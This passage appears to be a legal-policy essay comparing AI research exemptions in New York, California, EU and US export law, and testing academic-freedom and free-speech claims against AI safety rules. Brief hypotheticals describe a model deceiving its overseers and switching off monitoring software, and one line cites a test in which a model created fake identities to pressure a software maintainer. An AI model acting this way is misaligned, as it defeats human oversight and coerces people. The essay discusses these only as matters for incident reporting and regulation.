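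The letter mainly defended open models, which anyone can download and modify. The Alliance argued that a developer can't foresee everything strangers will do with such a model, so companies would stop releasing them in New York and start-ups would lose access. Universities have a similar interest because their researchers also study and adapt these models, and the universities' own exemption wouldn't help if companies stopped releasing them.

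But the letter exaggerated when it said the bill would make developers liable for "scenarios they cannot prevent". Under the June text, harm that someone else caused with a model counted against the developer only if that person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

The Alliance began an advertising campaign titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth" on November 23. Field (2025), in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* in The Verge, used Meta's advertising records to estimate that the campaign cost $17,000 to $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. Field asked nine member institutions whether they knew they were part of such a campaign, and none had commented by publication.

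The June bill banned releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act Hochul signed in March 2026 dropped that ban. Field describes the Alliance as part of the push to weaken the bill, but other groups also spent money against it, so nobody can say how much the advertisements contributed.

Companies and universities opposed a safety law through the same organisation in this campaign, but that is weak evidence that the universities saw the law as a threat to their autonomy. Joining an association doesn't mean endorsing each of its advertisements, and there is no sign that any faculty voted on it. The Alliance's letter was about open software and New York's economy and did not mention academic freedom.

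### California's size thresholds

California's SB 53 uses the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that the California law has no broad explicit exemption for universities. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also found no equivalent of New York's exemption in the California law. If Stanford trained a frontier model, it would have to report serious incidents as OpenAI does, and its revenue would also make it a large developer.

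Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the law also calls for a public computing cluster, which could give academic researchers some of the computing power that only companies can now afford.

Regulating by size avoids arguments about who counts as a scholar. It also looks more like a general law than New York's approach, because a developer's duties don't depend on what kind of institution it is. But size is a rough guide to danger. The AI Alliance pointed out in its letter that models are becoming more efficient, so a future model could be dangerous and still fall below the computing threshold. The revenue threshold would let a start-up with billions from investors and no customers escape the heavier duties, even if it was training a model purely for profit.

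### The EU's exemptions for research activities

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two research exemptions, and neither depends on who does the research. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

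*Recital 25* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), an explanatory passage in the act, gives respect for freedom of science as one reason for these exemptions. It also places even "product-oriented" research outside the act until release. A company can therefore develop a commercial system without complying with the act, but the exemption in Article 2(8) no longer applies once the system goes on sale. The exemption in Article 2(6) has no such time limit but requires research to be the system's only purpose.

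A company can also put a system into service by using it itself. Apollo Research argues that the act therefore covers AI systems that companies use internally, unless they built and use them only for scientific research. On this reading, a lab could keep an experimental model exempt for years, but it would lose the exemption if its engineers also used the model to write code for the company's products, as they do with most of their models. The act also covers a commercial chatbot that chemists use in a laboratory, because its developer didn't build it only for research.

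These exemptions are close to the functional argument that research should be protected no matter who does it. Neither article requires researchers to publish or to choose their own questions, which makes the exemptions generous to companies, though Article 2(6) leaves one important term undefined.

### A European definition of scientific research

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to define "scientific research" in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The definition matters because the GDPR gives researchers more freedom to reuse personal data collected for another purpose. It could affect other laws too. Wyber points out that the Commission is considering a common copyright exception for research, which would also need a definition. AI developers copy large amounts of text to train their models, so they have an interest in whether the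 exception would cover them.

The proposal is part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under the Commission's definition, research had to aim to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing, but could also serve a commercial interest. An AI company could meet this definition if it shared what it learned, but would have difficulty showing that it did if it kept everything secret.

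The EU's data protection bodies wanted a more precise definition of research. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, they recommended that research follow a systematic method and that researchers work independently and produce transparent, verifiable results. They also wanted to move the references to innovation and commercial interests into the explanatory text, because these should not decide whether something is research.

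EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states in the Council of the EU first dropped the Commission's definition. In a draft from early 2026, the Council of the EU (2026) still said that research should take place "in academic, industry and other settings". In a later paper for the Council of the EU, its presidency proposed a definition based on principles: autonomy and independence, a contribution to the public interest, the development of scientific knowledge, a systematic and ethical method, and transparent, verifiable results.

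A company could easily meet the requirement of a systematic method. Independence is harder to establish, because it is unclear from the list whom the researchers must be independent from. A corporate lab is largely independent from government, but if its researchers must also be independent from their employer's commercial interests, a lab whose managers can block a paper might not qualify.

The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that they will next negotiate with the Parliament and the Commission. Those talks had not begun on November 27, when Science Europe, an association of research organisations and funders, called for further changes in its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*. It wants the definition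 to depend on researchers' activities and methods rather than on whether the work is likely to lead to innovation. Negotiators had already reached a provisional deal in May on the separate part of the package that amends the AI Act, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports.

### Freedom to publish in US export law

American export rules require a licence to send some technology abroad. Sharing that technology with a foreign colleague inside the United States can also count as an export, which matters to AI labs because they recruit worldwide. But the rules exclude the results of "fundamental research", an idea that dates from the Cold War.

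In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was benefiting from open American science. President Ronald Reagan set the government's policy in 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, the results of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government was to use classification if national security required it to control federally funded research. The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development.

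The export rules once combined this idea with a test based on the institution. University research normally counted as fundamental, but under the 2010 rules of the export control agency, company research counted only to the extent that the researchers were free to publish without restriction or delay for proprietary reasons (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2010). *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2016) changed this, and the same test now applies to everyone.

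The Bureau of Industry and Security's current rule, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, covers research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. The researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. If they intend to publish and are free to do so, the resulting technology and software are not subject to the export rules. The bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explains that this holds even if a journal rejects the paper. Researchers may also delay publication briefly to check for patentable inventions, and may let a sponsor check that the paper doesn't reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied.

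Companies can use this exclusion, but not for results they decide to keep proprietary. Those results are subject to the export rules, though whether they need a licence depends on the technology, its destination and its recipient. If Google DeepMind held a paper back for six months for competitive reasons, the results would probably fall outside the exclusion during the delay and qualify once the restriction ended. A university would have lost the exclusion in the same way under a contract like Betty Dong's, which let a drug company veto publication of her thyroid study.

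Of the four approaches, this one comes closest to the reciprocity argument, because a company gets the exemption only if its researchers have one of a scholar's main freedoms. But it would be a poor model for a safety law, because a lab would lose its exemption if it withheld instructions for making a virus and keep it if it intended to publish them.

### One safety experiment under four sets of rules

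Suppose an AI company with billions of dollars in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations to find out whether models of that size learn to deceive the people who oversee them. The team works partly in New York, California and the EU. The company uses the model for nothing else and keeps the findings secret because they would help competitors.

New York and California would both regulate the project. Because the company hasn't released the model, it would not have to publish a report about it, but its safety framework would have to cover the model's internal use. It would also have to send both states summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from that use.

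Both laws make a small allowance for this kind of research. If a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, that can count as a reportable incident if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but not if it happens in a test designed to provoke the deception. If the same model also switches off the company's monitoring software when nobody is testing it, the company may have to report that within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

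The EU's AI Act would probably exempt the model despite the secrecy, for as long as the company used it only for this research. Under the US export rules, the findings would not qualify as fundamental research because of the secrecy.

The table compares this project with two variations. The last column covers a private university in New York with more than $500 million in revenue, whose project also falls within California's and the EU's rules.

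| | Company team, secret results | Company team, free to publish | University team, secret results |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Regulated | Regulated | Probably exempt, if secret work counts as academic research |
| **California's SB 53** | Regulated | Regulated | Regulated |
| **EU AI Act** | Exempt while research is the model's only purpose | Exempt while research is the model's only purpose | Exempt while research is the model's only purpose |
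| **US export rules** | Results subject to the rules | Results excluded, if the team intends to publish them | Results subject to the rules |

### Why an exemption doesn't prove a right

A legislature can exempt universities because it thinks they deserve autonomy, because they lobbied for it, or because regulating them would achieve little. It can also narrow the exemption later. New York's June 2025 text covered accredited universities anywhere, but less than a year later the state limited the exemption to those in New York. A constitutional right would restrict the legislature's power to make such changes. The lack of an exemption in California also doesn't prove that universities there have no such right.

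The AI Act's reference to freedom of science is the best evidence that lawmakers had a right in mind when they exempted research. But the reference is in the act's explanatory passages, which help judges interpret the law and do not create rights. If the EU repealed the research exemption in Article 2(6), a company would have to rely on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which allows proportionate limits on research.

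A company could still argue that New York's exemption is arbitrary, since the state would regulate a company's experiment but not an identical one at Columbia. Whether that argument would succeed depends on how closely judges examine the law. Even if the company won, New York could respond by abolishing the exemption for universities, leaving the company's duties unchanged.

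## Whether the right would defeat a safety restriction

If an American court gave a corporate lab the same autonomy as a university, the lab could resist a safety restriction only as well as a university can, and universities have a poor record of challenging general laws.

### Universities and general laws

In 1985 the University of Pennsylvania denied tenure to Rosalie Tung, an associate professor at its business school. She complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that investigates job discrimination. She said that her department chairman had harassed her and that the university had treated five men more favourably. The EEOC demanded her tenure file and those of the five men, but the university withheld confidential letters from scholars who had assessed the candidates. It argued that academic freedom includes choosing who may teach, and that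 reviewers would be less candid if the government might read their letters. It wanted the EEOC to prove in court that it had a particular need for the letters, beyond their relevance.

In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, rejected this argument. He said that in the earlier academic freedom cases, the government had been trying to control what people at universities said, or to replace a university's criteria for choosing teachers with its own. The EEOC was doing neither, and he called the infringement "extremely attenuated". He also thought the harm was speculative, since not every university kept its reviews confidential. He pointed out that taxes are not unconstitutional just because they leave a university with less money to compete for professors.

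Blackmun also worried that if universities could keep such files from the agency, publishers, musicians and law firms might want to as well. He saw "no limiting principle" in the university's argument. He was discussing a privilege under the ordinary rules of evidence, not the First Amendment, but a judge asked to extend academic freedom to an AI company would probably have the same worry. He did leave universities one important protection, writing in a footnote that "obvious First Amendment problems" would arise if the government tried to direct the content of speech at a private university.

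Law schools also lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), known as *FAIR*. They wanted to restrict military recruiters because they objected to the military's policy on homosexuality. Under a federal statute, their universities would lose certain funds unless military recruiters got the same access to students as the most favoured employer. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for all eight justices who took part, held that Congress could have imposed this rule directly, because it regulated the schools' conduct and left them free to criticise the military. The schools might have to email students about a recruiter's visit, but such speech was incidental to the regulation of conduct.

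The schools replied that turning recruiters away sent a message. Roberts answered that an onlooker wouldn't understand the message unless the school explained it. If an explanation were enough, people could turn any conduct into speech by talking about it, and someone could claim that refusing to pay income tax expressed an opinion of the tax authorities. An AI company that described a training run as an expression of its values would face the same answer, although it could reply that a language model, unlike an interview room, produces words.

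Even if the schools' conduct had been expressive, the law would have survived the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about burning a draft card. Under this form of intermediate scrutiny, the government may restrict expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to the expression if the restriction promotes a substantial interest that the government would achieve less effectively without it. Roberts added that the government doesn't have to prove that it chose the least restrictive method.

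### The recombinant DNA dispute in Cambridge

Neither Tung's files nor the recruiters involved dangerous research. A closer comparison is a dispute over recombinant DNA that began after biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. In 1974 many of them agreed to put off some potentially hazardous experiments. The next year, participants at a conference at Asilomar in California discussed how to resume them safely, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines with four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4.

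When Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, some of its own biologists objected, and the city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, took up the issue (Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). Vellucci, who had been fighting Harvard for years, asked at public hearings whether the lab's experiments belonged in one of the country's most densely populated cities. The city could act because it had broad powers over public health, including the power to remove "sources of filth and causes of sickness".

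On July 7, 1976, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. Scheffler writes that it covered all recombinant DNA work in the city. Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group whose members had helped start the dispute, wrote in *Current Opinion* that it covered only P3 and P4 experiments. The group's account is probably right because it was written at the time and is more specific.

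The council also appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. The board concentrated on the danger to the city and declined to consider the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering. In January 1977 it recommended safeguards stricter than the NIH's. The council's ordinance required each institution to write a safety manual, submit it to a city biohazards committee and train all its laboratory staff. According to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*, the final vote to let the research continue on these terms was unanimous, and even Vellucci supported it.

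*Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains that an institution that takes federal money for recombinant DNA research must follow the NIH guidelines in all such research, including privately funded projects. Companies without federal grants could ignore the guidelines, and *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes that critics were already complaining about this in 1976. Local rules did apply to companies. In June 1982 the biotechnology company Biogen was negotiating to grow genetically engineered bacteria at 100 times the scale that the city of Cambridge allowed. That month a Biogen technician poured five gallons of such bacteria down a sink there, and the company's president took water samples from the sewers.

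Scheffler argues that companies came to prefer towns with such rules because the rules made the attitudes of neighbours and officials more predictable. By 2024 ninety communities around Boston had rules on recombinant DNA, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Harvard and MIT are a more obvious reason for the cluster, but the rules evidently didn't drive the industry away.

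Neither university appears to have challenged the moratorium in court, so the episode is good evidence of what a city can do in practice but only indirect evidence of what a judge would allow.

### A constitutional right to do experiments

The dispute prompted lawyers to ask whether the Constitution protects experiments. Robertson (1978) argued in *Scientist's Right to Research* that it does, because scientists can't publish findings that the state has stopped them from making. In his view, choosing a question and publishing the answer would get the same strong protection as other speech. The government could regulate the physical conduct of an experiment to prevent injuries, but not to keep people from learning the result.

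In *Constitutional Constraints on Regulation* (1981), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, considered how such a right might work. It expected judges to use a test it credited to the legal scholar Thomas Emerson, under which the government would have to prove that it had compelling reasons and that no less drastic measure would be enough. Protecting health or the environment would count as a compelling reason, but a belief that there are things people should not know would not. The rules should regulate research rather than prohibit it where possible, and be temporary rather than permanent.

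The office was unsure about one kind of knowledge, how to change what it is to be human. It found no precedent and thought the Supreme Court might create a new exception. It was more confident about products, because a law that regulates the use of a technology rather than the research behind it normally faces only rational-basis review.

The political scientist Ira Carmen also defended scientists' rights. In *The Constitution in the Laboratory* (1981), he concluded that an outright ban on gene splicing would "abridge fundamental freedoms". But he distinguished a ban from a refusal to fund research, because funding agencies reject proposals over their content every day.

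The main objection is that the Supreme Court has never recognised such a right. It has protected reporters' access to some information, but the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that those cases usually concerned courtrooms and prisons, where the public has an interest in watching its government. That interest doesn't arise in a private laboratory. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), which upheld restrictions on travel to Cuba, Chief Justice Warren warned that a clever lawyer could describe almost any limit on action as a limit on information. If the Constitution protected whatever a publication depends on, it would seem to protect a reporter who breaks into an office. Barry McDonald, a law professor who later reviewed the arguments, cites Cass Sunstein's complaint that the law on this question is "ill-developed".

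Robertson's distinction is also harder to apply to AI than to genetics. Growing bacteria is clearly a physical act, while training a model is a lot of arithmetic. But the reason for regulating experiments was that they might hurt people, and a model that can break into computer systems might too. The state could fairly treat training as conduct if it feared the model's actions, but it would be regulating ideas if it feared only what researchers would learn from the model.

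### What academic freedom adds to free speech

The D.C. Circuit's *Emergency Coalition to Defend Educational Travel v. Department of the Treasury* (2008) shows that academic freedom may add little to ordinary free speech protection. Wayne Smith, an adjunct professor at Johns Hopkins, had taken 15 to 20 students to Cuba each January for a three-week course. In 2004 the government required such courses to last at least ten weeks, be taught only by full-time permanent staff, and admit only the university's own students. Johns Hopkins cancelled the course, and Smith and others sued.

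The judges assumed that Smith had a right to academic freedom but still ruled against him. They held that he could use it only against an attempt to control the content of his academic speech. The government wanted to deny tourist money to the Cuban state, not to control what he taught, so the judges applied the *O'Brien* test, and the rules passed. Smith objected that students could learn some things only in Cuba. The judges replied that law students might learn something from watching an execution, but that this doesn't make limits on prison visits censorship. An agency that limited the size of training runs for safety reasons could likewise argue that it was not regulating content, even if the limit made some experiments impossible.

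In a separate opinion, Judge Laurence Silberman doubted that academic freedom had added anything to Paul Sweezy's ordinary rights in 1957. Judge Harry Edwards left the question open. Byrne would point to a university's power to judge scholarship, but a safety regulator does not need to take over that power. Academic freedom would matter if an agency approved only the AI experiments it considered good science.

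### Source code and the hydrogen bomb

Academics have won important cases about software without relying on academic freedom. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. US export rules treated encryption software as a weapon and required him to get a licence to publish the code, so he sued. In *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a federal trial court ruled in 1996 that source code, the version programmers write and read, is speech. A Ninth Circuit panel agreed in 1999 and found the licensing scheme an unlawful prior restraint, but it did not extend the ruling to object code, the version that only a machine reads. The court later withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the decision is not binding precedent.

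Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also held that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. A company that wanted to publish the same code could have made the same argument.

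The government has also tried to stop people from publishing dangerous science. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Under the Atomic Energy Act, such information is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside the government. In *United States v. The Progressive*, a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article, reasoning that publishing it could endanger life itself. While the magazine was appealing, a newspaper published a letter with much of the same information and the government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on whether the order was constitutional.

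Mark and Scher apply these cases to AI. They think the First Amendment probably protects research itself and the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights. A model has vast numbers of weights, which instruct a machine, and nobody reads them as a message, so they resemble the object code in Bernstein.

On this view, classifying AI research and barring its publication would be a classic prior restraint. The government would need to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, a standard from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated that AI could cause destruction comparable to a nuclear weapon's, and they doubted that a speculative danger would meet the standard.

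They think a licensing requirement for releasing models is more likely to survive a challenge. Even if releasing a model is speech, they argue, a licensing scheme can stand if it has clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and if the government has to justify each refusal. A scheme may need fewer of these safeguards if it isn't aimed at content. A rule against models that give instructions for biological weapons is aimed at content, so it would face strict scrutiny. They think even this rule could survive, because in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Supreme Court let the government forbid training and advice to terrorist groups without proof that an attack was imminent.

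The comparison with *Holder* is only partly convincing, because the justices were deferring to the government on foreign terrorism and might not defer as much to a state agency on software. In a 2026 paper for TechFreedom, a think tank that opposes much technology regulation, Corbin Barthold argues that most current proposals to regulate AI would fail strict scrutiny. But the proposals he criticizes, such as bans on AI companions for children, concern what chatbots say to the public, so his argument is less useful to a company that wants to train a model without supervision.

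### AI companies' free-speech suits

AI companies have begun to test these arguments, with mixed results. The most relevant case so far is xAI's challenge to California's training-data law, which Judge Bernal refused to suspend. MLex (2026) quotes him as finding "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, but not the likelihood needed to suspend the law this early in the case. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI might therefore do better with specific evidence that disclosure would harm it.

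In the appeal, the Knight First Amendment Institute, which often defends speakers against the government, has supported California. It argues that judges should apply a relaxed standard to laws that give people accurate information about commercial products.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company raised a free speech defence, arguing that its users had a right to receive what the chatbots wrote. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case, saying she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech. The parties later settled.

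Anthropic had more success in March 2026 with a retaliation claim like Harvard's. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measure because she found that officials had probably punished the company for criticising them in public. None of these companies needed academic freedom to make its argument, and none was challenging a limit on training.

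### Four restrictions

The table compares four restrictions, assuming that each applies equally to a private university and a company that train models of the same size. No court has ruled on any of them in this form, so the results are predictions.

| Restriction | Right engaged | What the state must show | University | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish a safety framework and report incidents | Freedom from compelled speech | For factual disclosures about a product, a reasonable relation to a substantial interest; more if the law demands opinions | Probably loses, but has some chance against the duty to publish | Probably loses |
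| Ban on publishing a class of results | Free speech | To block publication in advance, direct, immediate and irreparable harm | Probably wins | Probably wins |
| Licence before large training runs | A right to research, if there is one; free speech, if training is expression | A rational purpose, or a substantial interest backed by evidence if a right applies | Probably loses if the standards are clear and concern safety | Probably loses on the same condition |
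| Wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | A right to research, if there is one | The same as for a licence | Probably loses | Probably loses |

The duty to report incidents resembles the EEOC's demand for tenure files. The state would learn about an accident without telling anyone what to study, so academic freedom would add almost nothing to a lab's case against the duty. The duty to publish a safety framework is more open to challenge. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Elon Musk's X Corp. would probably win its challenge to a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and disinformation. The judges thought the law forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A state would have a stronger case if it asked only what tests a developer runs than if it asked the developer to say how dangerous AI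 is.

A university might do slightly better here because the lenient *Zauderer* test was developed for advertising. If the university doesn't sell its model, a judge might not treat its safety framework as commercial speech and might require a stronger justification from the government. A company that gave its model away could make the same argument, so the university's advantage would come from not selling the model rather than from being a university.

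A ban on publishing is the restriction most likely to fail. Suppose Congress forbade anyone to publish methods that make training much cheaper, because they might help hostile states. The ban would be based on content, and officials would struggle to show that a particular paper would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The government would have a much stronger case for banning detailed instructions for making a virus.

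Mark and Scher think a company might get less protection than a university, but that seems doubtful for a scientific paper. Courts usually define commercial speech as speech that proposes a sale, and a paper doesn't become an advertisement just because its authors work for Google. But the company would have a harder time challenging a ban if it already kept such results secret for competitive reasons, because the ban would then change very little for it.

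The government could avoid some of these problems at universities by refusing to fund the research. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this constitutional if the government applied its conditions fairly. Refusing funds would have little effect on a lab funded by investment and subscriptions. The government's freedom to choose which projects to fund also has limits, and Judge Burroughs found that it exceeded them by cutting Harvard's grants in retaliation for protected speech.

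Requiring a licence to train AI models would raise the question of whether training is expression. A company could cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech" and struck down limits on the sale of data about doctors' prescriptions. The state would answer that it was licensing a powerful machine, and that a threshold measured in computing operations has nothing to do with ideas. If a judge agreed, the requirement would need only a sensible purpose to be upheld.

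If the judge instead recognised a right to research or to speak through training, the state would need evidence. In a 1994 case about cable television, the Supreme Court said that even under intermediate scrutiny the government must show harms that are "real, not merely conjectural". Germany's Constitutional Court required less when it let legislators restrict genetic engineering without proof of danger. An American state could cite the test in which an Anthropic model created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, and METR's estimate that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Neither shows that a catastrophe has happened, but intermediate scrutiny doesn't require that.

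The details of the licence would matter more than who applied for it. An agency that checked security and tested for dangerous abilities, with a deadline for its decision, would probably win against either a university or a company, but it would lose to both if it could refuse a licence because it disliked a model's politics. A university would have an extra argument only if the agency judged the scholarly merit of its project. A federal agency might also lose because it lacked the authority to issue licences, regardless of the applicant's rights. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency may license AI models, and that courts would insist on clear authority from Congress.

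Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the waiting period in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay. He opposes a general pause but would make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Researchers would still be free to publish, study the new model and keep working with the old one. The delay is about as long as the moratorium Cambridge first imposed on Harvard. It is also temporary, as the Office of Technology Assessment recommended limits on research should be.

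A university would have a more sympathetic case against the wait than a company, because it could argue that the state was delaying science, not just a product. It would probably still lose unless a court adopted the strongest version of the right to research and the state could have met the same danger with closer monitoring. A company would do better to attack the wording. "Much stronger" could mean many things, and an engineer who asks the new model to correct one line of code has arguably let it help. The Constitution forbids penalties under laws too vague to follow, and the Supreme Court struck down New York laws on that ground in *Keyishian*. A company can make this argument without being a university.

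### Risk without consent

A company might have a moral claim even where it has no legal one. It could argue that researchers may take some risks without everyone's permission because knowledge is so valuable and officials are so bad at deciding what people should learn.

This is partly right, because nobody can get the consent of everyone an experiment might affect. A rule that required it would let one person stop almost anything, including driving. Stopping research also exposes people to risks they didn't choose, such as dying while waiting for a delayed drug.

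But the philosopher Hans Jonas argued during the recombinant DNA debate that inquiry could claim complete freedom as long as it consisted of thought, which hurts nobody. Once scientists have to act on the world to learn about it, he thought, their actions should answer to the same rules as everyone else's. Medicine already works this way. The National Research Act of 1974 requires a board to review many federally funded experiments on people, and a doctor can't ignore a patient's refusal just because the results would be useful. It would be strange if researchers needed permission to expose a volunteer to a small risk but not to expose the neighbours to a larger one.

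Suppose a training run had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing an accident that killed a million people. That is an average of 100 deaths per run, and no ethics board would approve a medical experiment on those terms. Suppose the run would also lead to a treatment that saved 1,000 lives. Many people would then think it worthwhile, but the justification would be the lives saved, not the company's freedom of inquiry. Nobody has reliable figures like these for AI, so it matters more who estimates them, and a company that profits from the run is poorly placed to do so alone.

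The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a stricter test than adding up lives. He thinks people may expose someone to a risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but nearly everyone benefits from roads. An AI company could point to cheap software and new medicines that reach almost everybody, but it would still have to explain why its investors should receive most of the profits from a risk that everyone shares.

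Distrust of officials is a good reason to make the state justify any limit on ideas, but a weaker reason to let researchers decide how much danger is acceptable for other people, because those people can take part in the decision. Cambridge residents did so in 1976, through a review board that considered whether recombinant DNA experiments should go ahead. The board's members did not work for the laboratories, and they wrote that the universities' fear of losing money and staff had not entered their deliberations. They let the experiments go ahead with stricter safeguards.

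Cambridge could consult the people who lived near Harvard's laboratory. But a model capable of causing a worldwide catastrophe would also endanger people in countries with no say over the company or its regulator, and a vote in Washington or Sacramento would not amount to their consent.
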